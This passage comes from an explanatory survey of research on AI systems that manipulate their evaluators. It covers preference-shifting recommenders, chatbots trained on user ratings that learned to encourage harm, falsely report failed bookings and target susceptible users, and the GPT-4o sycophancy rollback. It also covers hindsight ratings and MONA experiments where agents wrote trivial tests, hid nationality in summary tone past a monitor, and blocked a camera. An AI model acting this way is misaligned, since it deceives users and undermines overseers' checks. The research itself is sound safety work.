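where x_t is the item the user picks, u_t her preferences at that step, u_0 her initial preferences, and u_t^random those she would have had under random recommendations. If an item appeals to her only because the recommender has changed her, it scores well on the first term and badly on the other two. A path-specific objective would leave out the first term. Because Carroll and colleagues keep it, their recommender can still gain by changing the user, and a large enough gain would outweigh the penalty.

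They tested the method on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle, all starting near 130 degrees. Users choose less randomly in some other parts of the circle, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving them there. The table compares long-term recommenders, which planned ahead, with short-sighted ones, which did not. Each figure is an average over 1,000 simulated histories, and the totals differ slightly from the sums of their parts because of rounding.

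| Recommender | Engagement by actual preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving nearly everyone's preferences to the same region. The items it showed users had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. With the penalty, users stayed much closer to both their initial and their natural preferences, but engagement fell by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this drop as slight, though a company that depends on engagement might disagree.

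The totals add up the same three quantities that the penalized recommenders were trained to maximize, so a high total mainly shows that the training worked. The simulation could not show whether the users were better off.

Those recommenders trained on the simulated users themselves. A designer of a real service would want to train on the learned model first, so the researchers tried that too. The penalized recommender then had a true total of 15.52, which the learned model estimated at 15.15. The unpenalized, manipulative recommender had a true total of 3.36, which the model estimated at 7.17. The model ranked the two correctly but estimated the manipulative recommender's total at more than twice its true value.

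The researchers chose a setting in which a recommender would benefit from manipulation, and they note that not every real service will be like that. They also expect real people to change in more complicated ways, for instance because their beliefs about the world shift.

### A person with several reward functions

Measuring a natural shift in someone's preferences does not show that a system should respect it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this problem with Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that request and order fast food, so whatever the assistant does goes against something she asked for.

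They model such cases with a dynamic-reward decision process. It has states s and actions a, like an ordinary decision process, but also a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers everything that affects her evaluations, including her beliefs and moods. The agent's action can change both, with probabilities

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ, which can score any step, including steps when the person is in a different state. She can therefore disapprove now of something she would welcome after manipulation. The process is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every reward function she could come to have.

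The main example is Bob, whose assistant can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, he rates each step of doing nothing at 10 and each step of conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing the theories makes him a believer, and he then rates conspiracy theories at 100 and doing nothing at −100. If the assistant stops showing them, he returns to his former views.

Over three steps, doing nothing earns 30 under Bob's initial preferences. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 if each step is scored by his preferences at the time, so an assistant that maximizes his moment-to-moment satisfaction will convert him. The same plan earns −300 if every step is scored by his initial preferences.

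Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, raises a different problem. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He pursues it only if his assistant encourages him. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it and scores each step of that life at −10.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what an assistant should maximize. The table shows what the assistant should do under each, over at least three steps, for Derek and for a version of Bob who starts out disliking conspiracy theories.

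| Notion | Preferences that score each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at that step | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | Those he ends up with | Convert him | Encourage him until the last step |
| Initial reward | Those he starts with | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have at that step if the system did nothing | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
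| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at that step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | Those he has now, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Privileged reward | A set that the designer declares correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | All those he could come to have, none of which may prefer inaction | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

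The initial reward corresponds to evaluation by current preferences, and Carroll and colleagues match it to the TI-ignoring algorithm. The natural shifts reward corresponds to a counterfactual baseline, like the one in the 2022 paper on recommenders or the policy baseline for path-specific objectives.

### What goes wrong with each baseline

Both baselines work well for Bob but badly for Derek. Without the assistant, Derek would keep his ambition to be a poet and never act on it, so his initial and natural preferences are the same. The assistant makes him a poet because those preferences favor it. The −10 could be any negative number, so an assistant that optimizes the initial reward can make a person arbitrarily unhappy by his own later standards.

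A TI-ignoring agent would do somewhat better than this, because it rereads Derek's preferences at every step and would stop encouraging him once he hated poetry, though by then it would already have turned him into a poet. Updating the preferences can also fail altogether. If Bob is already a believer when the assistant first records his preferences, it will keep him a believer, and when the designer asks him again, he will say he wants to remain one. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

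These examples are consistent with the earlier theorems, which concern only influence that the agent can use as a means to its reward. Under Carroll and colleagues' broader definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence whenever every best policy makes a person's preferences develop differently from how they would if the system did nothing. Even an agent rewarded for acting at random could have such an incentive. Derek's assistant gains nothing from his change of heart, so by the narrower definition his misery is a side effect, which the theorems do not rule out.

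Ignoring how a person changes can also hide harm. In another example, a reader enjoys clickbait at first and then becomes disillusioned with everything the service recommends. The initial and natural baselines both favour clickbait because they score it by the tastes of a reader who isn't disillusioned yet. An agent maximising real-time reward avoids clickbait until the last step, because the reader's disappointment lowers later scores. A design that removes an agent's reward for changing people may therefore also remove its penalty for changing them for the worse.

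Real-time reward has worse problems. Carroll and colleagues consider processes with two reward functions and one irreversible change between them. They prove that, over a long enough period, real-time reward favours influence if the average reward available after the change is higher than the best available without it. It can even favour a change that every version of the person opposes. Suppose someone scores inaction 5 and influence 0, but after being influenced scores them 25 and 20. Both versions of the person prefer inaction by 5 points, yet the system earns more through influence because the influenced version gives higher scores. Decoupled approval handles this case because the equal increase in both scores cancels out.

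Looking only one step ahead does not remove the problem either. It rules out plans that need several steps, but clickbait needs only one, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid it. A system that appears to look one step ahead may also behave as if it looked further. If a recommender always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, and engineers keep retraining it on the results, it can end up with the same policy as one that plans the session in advance.

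Only two of the eight notions leave both Bob and Derek alone, and both have the assistant do nothing. The constrained version forbids any change in how a person's preferences develop. ParetoUD is less strict and allows influence that none of the person's possible selves considers worse than inaction. Taylor, for example, cannot choose between becoming a cook or a teacher, and every possible Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD lets the assistant push Taylor towards either career, while over a longer period the constrained version would keep Taylor stuck until the last step.

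Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either risk harmful influence or are too cautious to be practical, but they do not prove that a ninth would fail. Their evidence for harmful influence is also better than their evidence for excessive caution. In every example where they compare all the notions, they judge the constrained version's behaviour acceptable or nearly so. Their case against caution rests mostly on tutors and therapists, whose value lies in changing people. The argument is good, but it depends on how often people's possible selves agree about such changes, which nobody has measured.

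### Which preferences deserve to count

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. Her digital trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want, but once she is energized she is glad of it and wants more nudges. Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's. Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but not let the assistant convert Bob to conspiracy theories. If they are right, no rule based only on the numbers can get both cases right. One could object that the model omits morally relevant facts, such as whether the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but doubt that designers could collect every such fact and include it in a reward function.

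Choosing a baseline therefore partly means choosing whose authority the assistant should accept. The advantages of using a person's present preferences are that she actually holds them, nobody has to guess at them, and the assistant's later actions can't have produced them. Parfit discussed a similar theory of rationality, the present-aim theory, on which a person should act on her present aims and give no special weight to her future ones. But Alice's case shows that present preferences can include a wish to overrule later ones, and by the time she wants fast food, those later ones are present. Present preferences may also be bad for the person who holds them. If a therapy chatbot serves the unhealthy patterns of thought that a client endorses on his first day, it will make it harder for him to question them.

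Using the preferences she would have had without the system leaves room for her to change her mind, as the traveller with the cut budget did. It also fits a common idea of responsibility, since the system gets no credit for changes it caused. But what would have happened without the system may be a poor guide to what is good for her. If a client would never have recovered alone, the chatbot plans for a client who never recovers. This approach also requires a definition of "without the system". Researchers who study how social media amplify content have compared real feeds with chronological feeds, random feeds, other recommenders and no platform at all. Whether a feed looks manipulative or harmless may depend on which of these it is compared with.

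A third candidate is what the user would endorse on reflection. In Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory (1952), the standard is how someone fully informed, impartial and calm would react. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), it is what people would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be. Endorsement on reflection best explains why honest evidence is better than a trick, since the user could learn all the facts and still approve of the evidence. But nobody can consult an ideal observer, so a designer would have to infer the ideal preferences from imperfect judgments, and Carroll and colleagues cite results showing that a learner cannot in general recover people's biases from their behavior. A designer who claims to know better than the user what she would want on reflection may also be imposing his own views.

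Philosophers have looked for a test that avoids choosing a single self. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves a person better off as she herself judges afterwards. Bob's case passes this test once he is a believer. Richard Pettigrew objected that the nudge may have corrupted her judgment, and proposed that she should approve of it both before and after. Bob's case fails this stricter test, which is the right result. ParetoUD extends Pettigrew's idea to long series of actions.

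But requiring the same preference before and after an explanation can also block honest help. The user who asked for a short connection preferred it only until the assistant explained the change of airports. If the test compares her ratings of the two flights, her uninformed preference counts against the direct flight. The designer could ask her about arriving on time rather than the flights, and she would probably give the same answer before and after the explanation. Such a question is much harder to find for political opinions or a choice of career.

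## Tests on language models and evidence from deployed assistants, 2023 to 2026

Language models trained on user ratings can learn to manipulate the users who rate them, at least when other language models play those users. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the assistant too eager to please, and said that a new training signal based on ratings from real users had probably contributed.

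The remedies have had less testing. Researchers have tested language models with two methods related to the four designs: feedback given after the outcome, and short-sighted training with an overseer's approval. Nobody appears to have published a test of a counterfactual oracle or of decoupled approval on language models.

### Training on a simulated user's thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots in four settings to earn thumbs-up ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta whose earlier safety training kept nearly all its replies harmless. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. In each round, the researchers collected new conversations, then trained the chatbot towards the best-rated ones and away from the worst.

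| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user feels drawn to something harmful, such as drug use | Encourage it |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | A user asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

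The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme with further training. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Only two of these settings clearly involve changing the evaluator or what she sees. In the booking setting, the chatbot gains by giving the user false information. In the advice setting, it gains by getting her to do something she will enjoy, because she then gives higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. In the other two, the simulated users already want encouragement or agreement, so a frozen copy of their preferences would reward the same replies.

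The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that most users rated replies sensibly and as few as 2% rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to use background information about each user to tell the two groups apart. It gave appropriate advice to the majority and harmful encouragement to the rest. It scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

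Such targeting requires information about the rater. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only the tricks that work on annotators in general. Getting ratings from someone other than the user would therefore leave fewer opportunities for targeting, even without any of the four designs.

Two attempts to repair the training had mixed results. The researchers first mixed in ordinary safety-training data, up to 75% of the total. In the therapy setting this barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to suggest that the user might not want to travel after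 all, which the filter was less likely to catch. The tampering detector in REALab had failed in a similar way.

These conversations lasted only one or two replies, so the chatbot could benefit from misleading people without a long-term plan. When the researchers trained over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. They attribute this to their training method and expect better long-term methods to make manipulation more effective.

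Williams and colleagues also let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when that meant misreading what the user had said. They acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Belief-based rewards need an accurate reading of what the agent believes, so a designer who took those beliefs from the chatbot's written reasoning could end up rewarding a convenient justification that doesn't match them.

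All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made them reward harmful replies. The researchers also call the advice setting unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows the effect of training on exploitable ratings, but not how many people give such ratings. They cite another 2024 study, by Wen and colleagues, which found similar effects with human evaluators in lower-stakes tasks.

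### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

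The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

However, the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. Neither of OpenAI's two public accounts compares versions trained with and without the ratings. So although the GPT-4o episode involved real users, it has several possible causes. The experiment by Williams and colleagues can attribute the change to ratings, but it didn't test real users.

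The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the training. If a rating favours flattery, a trial that uses the same rating will make a more flattering model look like an improvement. In small trials with real users, the model did well on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. It also did well on automated tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

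Nothing in OpenAI's accounts shows that the model changed its users' standards. People may just have liked being agreed with, as the simulated users in the politics setting did. Researchers could test for a change by giving each version of the model to a different group for several weeks and asking everyone to rate the same set of replies before and after. If the group with the flattering version became more generous in its ratings, the model would have changed their standards as well as pleased them.

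OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the problem, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should penalize advice that pleases a user today and disappoints her next month, but it also increases the reward for changing her standards permanently. A designer who measures satisfaction over a longer period therefore has a greater need for a judgment that the assistant did not shape.

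### Ratings given after the outcome

Another way to get a better judgment is to let the evaluator see the result of the advice before she rates it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) with chatbots that advise shoppers. After the user acts on the chatbot's advice, another program, the world model, simulates what happens next, and the evaluator rates the chatbot only after seeing this simulated outcome.

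In the main task, a shopper chooses among three products and has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see a table of each product's features, but the shopper can't. The researchers scored the shopper's true benefit as follows:

- 0 for buying nothing;
- −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement;
- for a suitable product, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

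Researchers first trained chatbots with standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using ratings given straight after the conversation. A large language model served as both the shopper and the world model. As training continued, satisfaction rose while the true benefit fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none of the three did. A chatbot trained with hindsight told the shopper that none met the requirement. With hindsight training, the true benefit rose.

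The researchers then tested two of the trained chatbots on 100 people each. Participants decided whether to buy a product, then rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
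|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People gave the two chatbots almost the same immediate ratings, although one left its users worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. A company that collected only thumbs-up ratings at the end of each conversation could not have told them apart.

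Liang and colleagues explain the difference by asking whose beliefs determine the rating. An immediate rating estimates

E[benefit | what the user believes after the conversation],

and the chatbot can raise this number by making her too optimistic. A hindsight rating instead uses

E[benefit | what the world model predicts].

The world model may make mistakes, but the chatbot cannot influence them if the world model never receives the conversation as input. The counterfactual oracle's scoring program is similarly independent, but with hindsight simulation the user reads the advice and acts on it.

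This removes one kind of influence on the evaluator. The formula assumes that what she wants stays fixed, and in practice she rates the chatbot with both the outcome and the conversation in mind. The invented assistant shows the difference:

| Option | Immediate rating | Rating after she sees the true result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6 | 6 |
| Engaging | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Persuade | 8 | 8 |
| Fake report | 9 | 1 |

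Hindsight exposes the fake report but doesn't counter Persuade, because she sees the poor work clearly but judges it by the more generous standards the assistant has given her. An assistant trained on these ratings would switch from faking reports to persuading.

The evaluator also needs to see an outcome. In the study with real shoppers, people who bought nothing received no further information, so if a chatbot talked someone out of a suitable purchase, that person's second rating would not reveal the mistake. The chatbot in the booking experiment had learned a similar tactic.

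These experiments are also the closest this section has to a test of frozen preference models. Liang and colleagues also used a version of RLHF that trains the chatbot to score well with a learned model of evaluators' choices, which is effectively a frozen preference model. The chatbot misled shoppers when that model had learned from immediate ratings, but the same training algorithm produced a helpful chatbot when the model had learned from hindsight ratings. This supports the earlier argument that a frozen model has to score results rather than appearances. It doesn't show whether freezing protects a user's preferences, because the shoppers' requirements never changed.

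### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted judge

*MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) addresses a different weakness, an agent's ability to prepare in one step for a reward in a later one. Researchers at Google DeepMind developed it for agents whose plans people might not understand well enough to judge. They distinguish single-step reward hacking, where one bad action earns a high reward, from multi-step reward hacking, which needs at least two actions that work together.

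MONA leaves out the later rewards that an ordinary agent counts. In state s, the agent chooses the action a that maximizes

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's approval. The approval estimates how much the action will help with the rest of the task.

In MONA, the overseer judges the action the agent takes, as in coupled approval, rather than a separate query action, as in decoupled approval. The researchers use the control-incentive theorem to show that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states and rewards. By the same analysis, the agent still has an incentive to manipulate the person who gives the approval.

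Suppose the invented assistant's user will give one rating now and ten more later, and persuading her adds 5 points to each. An ordinary agent counts all 55 points, while a MONA agent counts only the first 5. If she gives the first rating after the persuasion has worked, those 5 points still make Persuade the best option. An overseer who wasn't swayed by the reply would give Persuade a 3, but MONA does not provide such an overseer.

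### Easy tests, coded summaries and a blocked camera

The researchers tested MONA in three settings. The first two used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each. MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning received the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether later rewards affected earlier actions.

In the first, the model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes a program to pass them. Another language model checks that the tests are valid and correct, but not whether they cover the whole problem. The reward for the second step depends mainly on how many of the model's own tests the program passes. The model can therefore make that step easier by writing trivial tests.

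Ordinary training taught it to do this. When asked to sort a list of numbers, the model wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA-trained model used Python's sorting function. Across ten training runs with each method, the MONA-trained models earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

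In the second setting, the model summarizes a loan application and then accepts or rejects it after reading only the summary. A monitor penalizes any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicts the "correct" decision, while the applicant's finances predict it 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average without nationality is

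0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

With ordinary training, the model scored above 0.4. It had learned to write gloomier summaries for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and to use the tone when deciding. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its performance dropped sharply. The MONA-trained model scored about 0.4, and the swap made no difference.

The monitor probably didn't cause the coded summaries. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still used tone instead. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality. The result is still evidence that training can produce a hidden signal between two steps, but it is weaker evidence that the model learned to evade a monitor.

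The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid world without a language model. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects this, but an agent that first blocks the camera can push in a second box and earn a second reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from the original researchers' published data. The ordinary agent exploited the camera in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never exploited it and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

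MONA also retrained one agent that started with a policy of always blocking the camera, and the agent stopped doing so. MONA can therefore remove this kind of tampering as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

### What short-sightedness costs

An agent trained with MONA will usually earn less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way. In the programming and loan settings that was an improvement, because the ordinary agent's extra reward came from cheating. But like Christiano's approval-directed agents, a MONA agent may miss good strategies that its overseer fails to recognize. *MONA* gives the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. An overseer would probably not have approved the move, because it looked like a blunder to experts before it turned out to be brilliant.

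The loss need not be large if the overseer is good. Suppose the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do from each situation the agent could reach. The researchers prove that the trained agent will then do at least as well as the expert, because it picks the best next step at every point. When they added random errors to the approval in the camera setting, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well. Looking too far ahead brought back the camera trick, but a range of intermediate distances worked even with large errors.

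In the camera experiments, the approval came from a program that already knew how to do the task. Heath replaced it with classifiers that had learned to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to cheating. The best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath blames short training, at most 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original experiment. The absence of cheating is weak evidence because this agent could rarely push in one box, and cheating takes more skill, since it requires blocking the camera and pushing in two.

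MONA also does not prevent single-step tricks. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. The researchers say that MONA cannot fix sycophancy, because a flattering reply can earn its reward immediately. For the same reason, it would not prevent most of the behaviour in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. In 2025, the MONA researchers thought their method was probably unnecessary for the systems that existed then and recommended better monitoring first.

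### Should the judge see what happened?

In hindsight simulation, Liang and colleagues want the evaluator to see the outcome before she gives a rating. *MONA* proposes the opposite, that her approval should depend on whether an action looks sensible in advance, and tests what happens when it doesn't.

They returned to the loan task and based each summary's approval on the decision that a frozen copy of a language model made after reading it. They describe this as conceptually related to decoupled approval, because the agent could no longer coordinate with its later self. But the agent still wrote the summary being judged. It learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model responded to that tone. MONA's protection disappeared, even though the agent still looked only one step ahead.

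The two results are compatible because the tasks had different kinds of outcome. The chatbot can't change whether a television has 8K resolution, so showing the shopper the truth gives the chatbot nothing new to manipulate. In the loan task, the outcome was a reader's decision, which the summary could sway. Hindsight is therefore safer when the assistant can't influence the facts that hindsight reveals. If the outcome depends on someone's later reaction to the assistant's work, rewarding the outcome also rewards manipulating that person.

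All these experiments used small or older models and set up the opportunity to cheat in advance. The language-model tests of MONA also involved only two steps. The experiments can show that changing the reward affects what a model learns, but not how often a current assistant finds such opportunities in ordinary work.

### Designs that still need testing

The counterfactual oracle has attracted more theory than experiment. Researchers on the Scientist AI programme, which aims to build systems that predict but do not act, have suggested asking such systems only what would happen if nobody learned the answer. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects that the person asking does learn the answer, so the forecast describes a situation that does not occur. The experiment with 26 fictional companies had already shown how large the resulting error can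 be.

Asking an oracle for a forecast that stays true once people read it creates a different problem, because several forecasts may meet that condition and the oracle's choice among them can determine what happens. Suppose a founder asks how likely her company is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. A forecast of 10% might scare them off and so prove accurate, while a forecast of 90% might attract enough money to prove accurate too.

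Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range computed by a fixed rule, so that it has no choice in what to report. A simplified version of the rule starts with what would happen if the oracle gave no answer. It then adds whatever would happen if people acted on any figure already in the range, and repeats this until the range stops growing. For the fictional company that would make a profit of 6 if nobody read a forecast, the range starts at 6, extends to 7.8, then to 8.88, and approaches the self-fulfilling figure of 10.5, so the oracle would answer "between 6 and 10.5".

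The range still influences its readers, and Heitzig considers that influence the purpose of asking. Such an oracle is hard to train because it has to predict how people would react to every answer it might give, and erased episodes provide no evidence about that. Heitzig also notes that a range is hard to reward with a proper scoring rule, which the original design relies on.

The news-service experiment with path-specific objectives used small recommenders, not language models. *MONA* offers indirect evidence at best. It treats the recommender in *Agent Incentives* that earns reward for predicted clicks as a special case of its method, but does not test that case on a language model.

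Decoupled approval would be easier to try, since a language model can write a second reply to the same message in seconds. Researchers could send a user one reply and ask her to rate the other. They could compare ratings from users who received a persuasive reply with ratings from users who received a plain one. This would show whether persuasion raises the ratings of all second replies equally, as the design assumes, or mainly those of other persuasive replies.
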